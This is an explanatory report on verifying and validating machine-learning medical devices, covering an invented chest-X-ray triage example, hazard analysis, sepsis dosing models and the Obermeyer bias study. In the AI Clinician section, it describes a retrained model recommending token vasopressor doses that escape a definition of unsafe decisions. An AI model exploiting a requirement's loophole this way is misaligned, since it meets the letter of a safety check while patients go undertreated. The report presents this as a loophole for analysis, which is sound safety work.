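# Verifying and validating machine learning in safety-critical medical applications

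## What verification and validation mean for a learned medical system

In machine learning, a developer supplies examples and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. Manufacturers already sell medical products built this way, including programs that read scans and heart tracings. Errors in these products can delay treatment or send a healthy patient for a needless procedure, so regulators and hospitals want evidence that they work before anyone relies on them. Engineers divide this evidence into verification and validation, but software engineers, machine-learning researchers, device regulators and clinical scientists each define those terms differently.

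Most engineers learn verification and validation as two questions, which the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed in 1984, according to GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and for verification, "am I building the product right?" A thermometer that reads to within 0.1 °C, as its specification requires, passes verification. It may still fail validation if the ward needed one that works on a sleeping infant.

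Pullum argues in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering, that these high-level definitions stay the same when part of a system is a learned model, but that the way verification and validation are practised has to change. This report uses the terms in keeping with that view. Validation means gathering evidence that what the model learned serves the medical purpose. Verification means gathering evidence that the trained model meets its written requirements, which are statements about its behaviour that a test or a proof can confirm or refute.

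### A worked example and its vocabulary

In an invented example, a hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a day, which wait in a queue until a radiologist reads them. About 2% of them, 10 a day, show a pneumothorax, in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has partly or wholly collapsed. A large one can kill quickly. A device gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and moves it up the queue if the score passes a threshold. It makes no diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every image. That description is the device's intended use, meaning the patients, setting, users and decision for which the manufacturer offers it.

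The developer divides the labelled X-rays into three separate sets. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its scores on the training set match the labels. The developer uses the tuning set to choose settings, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. The developer keeps the test set out of both steps and uses it to measure the finished model.

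Testing also requires a reference standard, which is the method for deciding the true answer for each X-ray, such as a panel of radiologists or a CT scan of the same patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it that the model does not flag. The example device has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90%, so on an average day it flags 9.4 of the 10 collapsed lungs and misses 0.6, or three every five days. It also flags 49 of the 490 X-rays that show no collapse, so only 16% of its flags are right. This share depends on how common the condition is. Ngwu (2026) makes the same point in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* about moving a threshold from a specialist centre to primary care. In an emergency department where 10% of X-rays showed a collapsed lung, 51% of the same model's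 flags would be right, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

Sensitivity and specificity are each measured at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the X-rays that score 0.3 should show a collapsed lung. A model can have a high AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged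 but make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use, for instance after the hospital buys new portable X-ray machines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such differences data drift. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, warns that users may not notice them.

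### The rival meanings

Even within software engineering, the terms are less settled than the two questions suggest. Boehm's 1984 article, as reproduced in course slides from UC Irvine, formally defines verification as checking whether the products of one development phase meet the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the finished software against the software requirements. A developer who compares a finished model with its written accuracy target is therefore validating it by Boehm's formal definition but verifying it by his slogan.

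Machine-learning researchers use "validation set" to mean the data used for tuning. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (Haimerl and Reich, 2025) follows this usage but warns that "validation" means something different in device regulation. Confusing the two meanings can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer scores twenty candidate models on a tuning set of 200 images, and each model would be right on 90% of all X-rays. Chance alone will spread their scores from roughly 86% to 94%, and the developer keeps the model with the highest score. (The spread is narrower if the models tend to fail on the same images.) A reader who sees "validation accuracy 94%" in a brochure may mistake a score raised by chance for clinical evidence. In its draft, the FDA tells manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning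 when they apply to sell a device.

In medical-device law, validation in the classical sense requires objective evidence that a device's specifications conform with user needs and intended uses, according to Haimerl and Reich. The American rules on design validation, as the FDA draft cites them, also called for tests of production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. A new regulation that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 took effect on February 2, 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page. The unofficial copy of the definitions section at CustomsMobile's *§ 820.3* no longer contains the agency's own definition of validation and refers readers to ISO 13485 and ISO 9000 instead. Many documents still quote the old wording, including the 2025 draft, which the FDA has not yet made final. The agency regards the ISO requirements,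 taken as a whole, as substantially similar to the old ones, so a validation plan written before 2026 probably needs new citations more than new tests.

Clinical scientists who work with wearable sensors split validation in two. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, wrote for products that turn signals from mobile sensors into health measures, such as a wristband that estimates sleep. Their framework has three steps:

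- Verification is a bench test of the sensor against specifications fixed beforehand. An engineer bolts an accelerometer to a shaking table of known acceleration and compares the readings.
- Analytical validation tests the algorithm in people against a reference standard, for example estimated sleep times against a laboratory sleep recording.
- Clinical validation asks whether the measure identifies or predicts a meaningful clinical state in a defined population and context of use.

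Goldsack and colleagues split validation in two because validation of hardware and software traditionally confirms only that a product measures what it claims to measure. A wristband could pass that test by counting steps perfectly, even in patients whose disease has no bearing on how much they walk. They took the two halves from an FDA and National Institutes of Health glossary of biomarkers, and they found little agreement among the six guidance documents they compared: some split validation and some did not, and two, including the glossary, defined validation but not verification. One of the six appears to be a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, and the FDA withdrew its version in January 2026, as Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports. V3 leaves out clinical utility, which is whether anyone's health improves when clinicians use the product. Validation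 as used here includes it, since a model that changes nothing for patients does not serve the medical purpose.

The table shows how each usage relates to the two questions. Its last column shows how each community would classify the same result, the example device's 94% sensitivity on a test set.

| Usage | Word for "built right?" | Word for "right thing?" | Accuracy on a test set counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
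| Boehm's two questions | verification | validation | disputed |
| Boehm's formal definitions | verification during development, validation at the end | none | validation |
| Machine-learning papers | testing | none ("validation" means tuning) | testing |
| Medical-device law | verification | validation | either or both |
| V3 | verification for the sensor, analytical validation for the algorithm | clinical validation | analytical validation |
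| Usage here | verification | validation | verification, and part of validation |

Measuring accuracy on a test set is arguably validation, because the X-rays come from real patients and the answers come from an independent reference standard, so the test does more than check the system against a document. It is also arguably verification, because the developer chose both the patients and the label, and the test compares the measured accuracy with a written target. The FDA draft allows both readings, since it defines test data as data for both verification and validation.

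A workable rule is to classify a test result by the claim it is used to support. A test set can be used to verify, within sampling error, that a device's sensitivity is at least 90% on a particular kind of X-ray. Validating the claim that the device finds the patients whose X-rays need to be read first also requires showing that the test patients resemble those in the queue and that the label represents the clinical need. The accuracy figure cannot support either premise, so both need other evidence.

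### How a model passes one check and fails the other

Suppose the pneumothorax device must reach a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85% on X-rays from the hospital's archive. It reaches 94% and 90% and passes verification. A radiologist then sorts the test set's 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs by whether the patient had already been treated. In 80 of them, the patient has a chest drain, the tube that lets the trapped air out, and the model flagged 79 of those. In the other 20, nobody had yet treated the patient, and the model flagged 15. Its sensitivity is therefore 75% for the untreated patients, the ones whose place in the queue matters.

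The network may be responding to the tube. If so, the tube is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the medical sign. The requirement was faulty either way, because it gave full credit for patients who did not need urgent attention.

A model can also serve its purpose but fail a requirement. Suppose a second version finds untreated collapsed lungs reliably, and radiologists reach those patients twenty minutes sooner during a trial period. One requirement is that turning an image by two degrees, about what happens when a patient lies slightly askew, may change the flag on at most 1 X-ray in 1,000. In the test, it changes the flag on 30 in 1,000. This model learned to detect the right condition, but small rotations change its flags too often. The team can retrain it, or argue that the limit was stricter than the purpose requires and record the reasons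 in the safety case, the structured argument that the device is acceptably safe. The failed test still matters despite the good trial result, because the trial may have included few crooked images.

Requirements can also be flawed if they weight all errors equally. A program that flagged nothing would be right on 98% of the hospital's X-rays, while the example device is right on 90%. Haimerl and Reich object to plain accuracy because a missed diagnosis and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. They report that most papers in a sample of recent medical studies measured performance without regard to that difference. In their calculations, the overall risk rose by as much as 196% when the ratio between the two harms changed tenfold.

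The example device shows how much the ratio can matter. Suppose a higher threshold would give it a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. It would then miss 2 collapsed lungs a day instead of 0.6 and raise about 10 false alarms instead of 49, and its accuracy would rise from 90% to nearly 98%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed collapsed lung. The two settings break even at 28, so the lower threshold is better, despite its lower accuracy, for anyone who thinks a missed collapsed lung is worse than 28 X-rays needlessly moved up the queue. That is a clinical judgement, which can't be derived from the test set and has to be supplied to the requirements from outside.

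### Where ordinary software practice breaks down

A conventional program that calculates drug doses has a specification that gives a formula, such as a number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight up to a maximum. A programmer turns the formula into code, a reviewer can trace each line back to a sentence in the specification, and a tester can work out the right dose for any patient by hand. If the program gives the correct dose when the formula's result is just below, at and just above the maximum, testers have good reason to trust it for values in between. When a test fails, the program has a defect and a programmer fixes it.

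The pneumothorax model has no chain from specification to code, and no sentence in any document corresponds to a particular weight. Engineers can review the training program line by line, find no faults, and still learn almost nothing about which X-rays the model flags, because that behaviour depends on weights learned from the data. The developer could not easily write the missing specification either. A complete description of how a collapsed lung looks in every patient, posture and exposure would make the learning unnecessary. Requirements therefore have to describe the model from the outside, through its error rates and how its output may change when the input changes. They must also cover the data, but Pullum notes that there are no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough, and that size alone does not ensure that it covers the conditions of use. Testers also cannot assume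 that the model behaves as expected on values between those they tested, since a slight change to an input can change a network's output radically.

An oracle is a tester's means of knowing the right output for an input. For the dose calculator, the oracle is the formula. Pullum cites a 2019 survey in which engineers named the lack of an oracle among the main difficulties of machine learning. A tester can generate a million new dose requests overnight and check them all against the formula, but every new X-ray needs a panel or a CT scan before it can be used as a test. Even then the answer is open to doubt, because Goldsack and colleagues treat a "gold standard" as only the best measurement on which people currently agree. Systems that write free text, the subject of an FDA discussion paper (2026), may have many acceptable answers to the same input.

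The same survey lists imperfection, meaning that nobody expects a learned model to be right every time. If the requirement is 90% sensitivity, a model can miss 10 in 100 pneumothoraces and still meet it, so a tester cannot tell from one wrong output alone whether the model violates the requirement. Verifying accuracy therefore requires statistical testing, with sample sizes and margins of error.

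Learned models are also harder to repair. In conventional software, a programmer who changes one module can concentrate on retesting that module and whatever depends on it. Pullum lists the corresponding problem for learned models as "change anything, change everything". Suppose the developer adds 200 X-rays from the new portable machines and retrains the pneumothorax model. Retraining may change every weight, including those that matter for images from the old machines. The new version may again score 94%, missing 6 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the test set, but they may be a different 6. Up to 12 of those 100 patients would get a different answer from the two versions, even though the reported sensitivity stayed the same. Evidence about the old version therefore does not automatically apply to the new one. To find out which answers have changed, a developer has to run both versions on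 the same X-rays and compare the results for each image.

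## Turning the intended use and its hazards into testable requirements

The pneumothorax device had to reach a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%. Safety engineers derive such limits from the intended use. They list what could go wrong in the clinic, rate how bad and how likely each outcome is, decide how much of that risk the model may cause, and set a limit they can test the model against. A developer who copied the limits from a competitor's brochure would not know how patients could be harmed when a model falls short of them.

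### Stating the intended use

The intended use determines which patients the evidence has to cover. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance from the MHRA, Britain's medical-device regulator, divides a statement of intended purpose into four elements: what the device does and where it fits in the clinical workflow, the patients, the users, and the environment, including the equipment the device works with. If a manufacturer does not name the patients, the MHRA assumes the widest possible population. The MHRA generally considers a statement suitable only if it claims testable performance.

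In one of the agency's examples, the maker of a program for diabetic eye disease first offers it for monitoring "patients with diabetes", although all the training data came from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The rewritten intended-use statement names trained optometrists as the users, limits the patients to adults in that age range with confirmed type 2 diabetes, specifies the disease stage and the scanners, and states a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least 88%. In another example, a manufacturer wants family doctors to use its gall-bladder software but has tested it only on ultrasound images that specialists took at a single centre, a problem that takes two years to correct.

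For the pneumothorax device, the statement might read: "The device scores frontal chest X-rays of adults and moves those with a suspected, untreated pneumothorax up the reading queue. A radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours, flagged or not." The word "adults" means the device must reject a child's X-ray. "Untreated" excludes patients with a chest drain from the sensitivity calculation. The second sentence depends on the hospital's staffing and practice, so the developer cannot guarantee it alone.

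That promise also matters in law. The US regulation on triage software for medical images, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes a device that does not remove cases from the reading queue and leaves the standard of care as the default for every case. According to the FDA's classification page, the software passes on only the priority or notification from its image analysis. Some products do less. For example, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags X-rays without reordering them, according to the intended use reproduced by Innolitics.

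The FDA has cleared BriefCase, a pneumothorax triage product whose sensitivity and specificity are close to those of the invented device. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American rules from a society of regulatory professionals, gives a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 X-rays. The clearance doesn't show that the same figures would be good enough for a device that decides which X-rays a radiologist can skip.

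### Listing what can go wrong

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the standard, a manufacturer identifies hazards and the situations in which they expose someone to harm, estimates and evaluates each risk, reduces the unacceptable ones, evaluates the remaining risk, and monitors the device after it goes on sale. The standard does not prescribe a method for finding hazards, and two methods from other industries are in use for machine learning systems.

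HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team applies a fixed set of guide words to each flow through a plant, asking, for example, what would happen if there were no flow. Variants for computer systems do the same with flows of information. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant whose guide words are omission, commission (doing something nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. The paper's model recommends doses for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learns which sequence of actions earns the highest reward.

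Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant looked for hazards in the delivery of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Under "omission", they listed a patient receiving no vasopressor. Under "incorrect", they listed three hazards, including a sudden jump between two consecutive doses, which can make blood pressure plummet or disturb the heart's rhythm. They left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether starting the drug sooner helps. They listed 19 possible causes of the sudden jump. Five were in the model's design and training, and the rest included a kinked line, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting bad advice through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

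The team then wrote a main requirement, that sudden changes in the recommended dose be close to clinicians' practice, and five supporting ones about the model's inputs, reward, cost function, settings and training patients. They reported that their first model met all five supporting requirements. It still recommended at least one sudden change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute for 35% of 2,160 test patients, while the doctors who had treated those patients made such a change for 3%. The team found this problem only by measuring the model's output, because meeting the design requirements had revealed very little about its behaviour. A modified model reduced the share of patients with such a change to 8%. The main requirement contained no number, so there is no way to tell whether 8% is "close to clinicians' practice".

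A team that applies the same guide words to the pneumothorax device's flag soon has a list:

- Omission: a collapsed lung gets no flag, because the model scored it too low or because the X-ray never reached the model.
- Commission: a healthy patient's X-ray jumps the queue.
- Early: the model scores a preview before the X-ray machine has finished processing the image.
- Late: the flag appears after the radiologist has already opened the X-ray.
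- Incorrect: the flag lands on another patient's X-ray.

The guide word "omission" alone would not have exposed the chest-drain problem, in which most of the patients the model missed were untreated. Unlike a broken network cable, which loses X-rays regardless of the patient, a learned model can miss some kinds of patient more often than others. The team therefore has to repeat the guide word for each kind it can think of, such as patients without a drain, those lying down and those X-rayed on a portable machine.

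STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is based on a theory that accidents happen when inadequate control lets a system violate its safety constraints, which can occur without any part breaking (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback. For each control action, the analyst then asks whether it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

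*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) analyses how a clinician makes diagnoses with the help of a machine learning system, and identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios. Some of the unsafe actions are the clinician's, such as failing to check the system's output or ignoring its advice altogether, and these can occur even when the model works as designed.

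In the pneumothorax example, the radiologist controls when each X-ray gets read. One unsafe action is to leave the unflagged X-rays until the end of the shift because the lack of a flag feels like an all-clear. A HAZOP of the flag alone would probably miss this, since the danger comes from how the radiologist interprets an X-ray without one. The remedy could also be added outside the model, by having the worklist raise an alert for any X-ray still unread after three and a half hours.

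Hagiwara and colleagues argue that HAZOP pays too little attention to how clinicians interpret and trust a system, but this seems overstated, since Jia and colleagues identified automation bias using a HAZOP variant. The STPA study also left out data quality and image acquisition. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for machine learning devices, in which over 80% of the events involved problems with acquiring data. The true share may well be lower, because a missing reading is easier to notice than a wrong prediction. STPA can also produce constraints that are too vague to test. One constraint in the diagnosis study is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which cannot be tested until someone defines how much reliance is too much.

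### From a hazard to a number

Suppose the pneumothorax team decides that missed flags may contribute to at most two cases of serious harm a year. ISO 14971 requires top management to set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it does not supply that figure.

The example device's 0.6 misses a day add up to about 219 a year. The number of patients harmed depends on what happens to an unflagged X-ray. If the device only sorts the queue, a radiologist reads the X-ray a few hours later. If 1 in 200 patients suffers serious harm during such a wait, the expected harm is about one case a year. Most of that risk existed before the hospital bought the device, when every patient waited.

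Now suppose the hospital uses the same model to rule patients out, so that nobody reads the unflagged X-rays that a radiologist would have read before. If 1 in 5 patients with an unrecognised collapsed lung suffers serious harm, the 219 misses lead to about 44 cases of serious harm a year. The expected harm is 40 times greater than in the first use, although the model and its sensitivity are the same.

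The team derives the required sensitivity from the limit of two cases. For sorting, two cases correspond to 400 misses a year. The team reserves 35 of these for X-rays that never reach the model because the network or other software fails. That leaves 365 for the model, or 10% of the year's 3,650 collapsed lungs, which gives the required sensitivity of 90%. For ruling out, two cases correspond to only 10 misses, so the sensitivity would have to be at least 99.7%. The example device falls far short of that, and a test set of 100 collapsed lungs would give too wide a confidence interval to confirm it.

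The calculation also shows why the requirement has to include the word "untreated". If all ten patients a day are untreated and the model finds only 75% of them, it misses more than 900 a year. The expected harm is then between four and five cases, which is over the limit, even though the overall test result was 94%.

When a device sorts X-rays for a radiologist who reads them all, each false alarm delays the unflagged X-rays, including those of patients the model missed. An X-ray might wait three hours, during which about 60 more arrive. At a specificity of 90%, about 6 of these are false alarms that go ahead of it, and if one radiologist spends two minutes on each, they add 12 minutes to the wait. At 85%, they add about 18. A team that will accept no more than 20 added minutes can therefore require a specificity of at least 85%.

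The table lists the resulting requirements. The limits in the last four rows are also invented. The timing limit is generous, since RAPS reports that BriefCase took 13.1 seconds to send a notification.

| Hazard | Requirement | Responsible part |
|---|---|---|
| An untreated collapsed lung gets no flag | Sensitivity of at least 90% in adults without a chest drain | Model |
| Healthy patients jump the queue | Specificity of at least 85% | Model |
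| The X-ray never reaches the model | Fewer than 1% of X-rays unscored, each visibly marked as such | Network and device software |
| The flag comes too late | A score within 60 seconds for 99% of X-rays | Device software |
| The flag lands on the wrong X-ray | No mismatch in 10,000 test transfers | Device software |
| An unflagged X-ray waits too long | An alert for any X-ray unread after 3.5 hours | Hospital worklist |

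Teams should write down their acceptance criteria before they see any test results. Otherwise the results could influence the criteria, as ISO (2026) warns in the final draft of its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The draft also separates the criteria for accepting the device, such as 90% sensitivity, from the criteria for accepting a risk, such as two cases of harm a year.

According to the same draft, the ISO 14971 process applies unchanged to devices that use machine learning. The draft adds no requirements, but it gives advice on risks such as biased training data. BSI's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, the catalogue entry for the British edition, also mentions model drift and continuous learning. The draft excludes large language models and other generative AI.

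HAZOP works unchanged for everything around the model, such as image transfer and patient identifiers, but for the model's own output it needs the extra questions about kinds of patient. The four steps of STPA also carry over, and Hagiwara and colleagues only had to add the system's explanations to the control diagram. Estimates of likelihood transfer less well, because an engineer can measure a pump's failure rate on a bench and expect much the same rate in another hospital, whereas a model's miss rate depends on the mix of patients and machines. The team therefore has to estimate the miss rate again when that mix changes.

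### Defining unsafe doses for the AI Clinician

In the pneumothorax example, a CT scan can show whether the model was right. Treatment decisions often have no such reference standard. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours for patients with sepsis. It learned from the records of past intensive-care patients, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. It had no separate penalty for dangerous doses.

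Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added that element afterwards, using AMLAS, a published process for building safety evidence about learned components. Expert clinicians helped them define four situations in which a patient probably receives too much or too little of one of the drugs. The table gives their definitions, with pressures in mm Hg, and shows how often doctors had made each decision. Blood pressure here is the mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to the patient's fluid volume.

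| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
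| Maximum fluid dose | Blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or more | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Doctors made at least one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The rows add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions fall under two of them. For the same patients, the original AI Clinician chose an unsafe dose 20,079 times, nearly 7% less often. Since medicine has no sharp cut-off for low or high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The system did better than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, withholding fluid from a patient who seems to need it, the difference could have been due to chance.

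They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every unsafe decision, a value they found by trial and error. The new version chose unsafe doses 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors. Unsafe doses still made up 1.9% of all its decisions, and the study set no limit that the system had to meet. A penalty makes the model less likely to choose an unsafe dose but does not rule it out. A separate simulation study examined whether intensive-care doctors would reject such advice.

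An ordinary rule applied to the model's output could block all four decisions and bring the count to zero, but it would also block doses that some patients need. For example, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure above normal after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues also suspect that their data included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. When doctors make an "unsafe" decision in more than half the cases where it is possible, the definition probably includes some reasonable practice as well as mistakes.

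The definitions also leave a loophole. The retrained system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which Festor and colleagues read as a possible attempt to correct untreated low blood pressure. But any dose, even one too small to help, takes a decision out of the table's first row. Requiring the patient's blood pressure to recover would close the loophole, but we cannot tell from past records how a patient would have responded to a dose they were not given.

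Those records also cannot show whether making the system safer reduced its performance. Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the system's policy at 99.5 before retraining and 90 after, compared with 0 for the doctors, and concluded that performance hardly suffered. The estimates come from patients whom doctors treated without the system's advice, and they depend on the reward function, as the study acknowledges, so they are weak evidence that patients would do better with the system.

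### When nobody agrees on the right treatment

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, used the AI Clinician to argue that developers cannot fully specify such a system. Doctors treat sepsis in different ways, nurses adjust the treatment minute by minute, and opinion on the best balance of fluids and vasopressors keeps changing. The system also has less information than a doctor. Its records omit the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath, for example, so it might recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. They also argue that leaving the final decision to a doctor does not solve the problem, because the doctor must either work out the treatment independently, and so gain little from the system, or accept its advice blindly.

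The system's developers conceded part of this in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a response to earlier critics. They agreed that experts are uncertain about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors, and that their first model could have learned some wrong decisions. They wrote that the model was therefore not ready for clinical use.

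Festor and colleagues reply that people who disagree about the best dose can still agree that some doses are obviously dangerous. Habli co-wrote both that study and the HAZOP study by Jia and colleagues, so he evidently considers a partial specification worth writing. Another reply is to ask clinicians for the missing requirements. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews and simulations with them. For an autonomous infusion pump, for example, they might ask for a manual override. The university presents this as one approach among several. Some of its sample requirements, such as that clinicians must be able to build trust in AI, would need much more work before anyone could test them.

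In 2020, Habli and colleagues proposed continuing to update the safety argument with evidence from use after the product ships. That is sensible for a field in which best practice changes, but it doesn't establish whether the system is safe enough for a hospital to start using.

The replies succeed for verification. A developer can list dangerous doses, test for them and add to the list, and Festor and colleagues name further candidates, such as giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with heart failure. The objection still holds for validation, because the requirements allow a wide range of doses between too little and too much. Only a comparison of patient outcomes can show whether the system's choices within that range are better than a doctor's.

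## Checking the data and the labels

Testing for 90% sensitivity in untreated adults is only useful if the labels are right and the test patients resemble the patients the model will be used on. Checking the labels comes first, because training fits the model to whatever target the developer chooses. If that target differs from the medical need, more data will only fit the model more closely to the wrong target.

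### Validating the training target

Developers often train on a proxy label, something already in the records that stands in for what they want to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

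The researchers had the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost similarly for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A tester checking the algorithm against a written requirement about cost would have passed it.

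The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes. The gap arose because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, and so cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. In a simulation, the researchers replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

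Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
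| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ modestly in how much cost and illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. Review by doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

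Cost was a defensible choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the industry judged such algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, so the true gap may be wider. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

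The developer of the pneumothorax device could make the same mistake by searching old radiology reports for the word "pneumothorax". The label would then cover patients who already have a chest drain and, if the search is crude, reports that read "no pneumothorax". To find such mismatches, the team can draw 200 records at random, ask a clinician which patients needed an urgent reading, and compare the answers with the labels. It can then repeat Obermeyer's comparison with an outcome not used in training, such as whether a doctor inserted a drain within the next day. If patients with the same score receive drains at very different rates in two hospitals or two age groups, the label probably means different things in each.

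### Relevance and completeness

Under AMLAS, the process that Festor and colleagues followed for the AI Clinician, developers write requirements for the data as well as the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the data requirements into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Developers must give a written justification for any shortfall.

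Relevance is how well the data match the intended use. For a system that reads X-rays in British hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring images that represent the machines used there, so that the model doesn't learn from artefacts of machines found only abroad. A team can check this by listing the machine, hospital, date and patient's age for every X-ray and comparing the list with a recent month of the hospital's X-rays. The FDA draft allows developers to clean their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that reflect real use. For example, deleting blurred X-rays from the test set makes it unrepresentative unless the finished product also rejects blurred images.

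Completeness means that the data cover the conditions in which the device will work. To check this, the team lists every combination of the relevant factors and counts the X-rays in each. Three types of machine, three postures, four age bands and two sexes make 72 combinations. A test set with 100 collapsed lungs has fewer than two per combination on average, and many combinations will have none. Filling every gap is rarely practical, so the team has to decide which ones matter, starting from the hazard analysis. A gap among patients lying down under a portable machine is serious, because those patients are often too ill to stand.

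Gaps also occur within a patient's record. Hawkins and colleagues cite rates of 30% to 80% for missing values in clinical data. One of their examples is filling in missing blood pressures with an estimate based on age. A team that does this should check whether the values are missing at random. Nurses may measure blood pressure more often in patients who look unwell, and the estimates would then be too pessimistic for everyone else.

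### How label errors distort measured accuracy

Small labelling errors can invalidate a test when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. The readers label all 20 correctly but wrongly mark 2% of the other 980 as positive. This adds about 20 false labels, so the test set appears to contain about 40 cases. A perfect model would flag only the 20 real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50% and it would fail the 90% requirement.

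The example device would appear slightly better than the perfect model. It flags 18.8 of the 20 real cases. It also flags about 2 of the 20 falsely labelled X-rays, because it raises false alarms on 10% of healthy patients. Its measured sensitivity is therefore about 52%, and a buyer comparing the two models on measured sensitivity would choose the worse one.

Cases that the readers miss distort the result differently. If they overlook 2 of the 20 collapsed lungs and make no other errors, the perfect model's measured sensitivity is still 100%, and its two extra flags count as false alarms. But a model that misses the same two patients also has a measured sensitivity of 100%. Those two are probably the subtle cases, where a tester would most like to know how the model performs.

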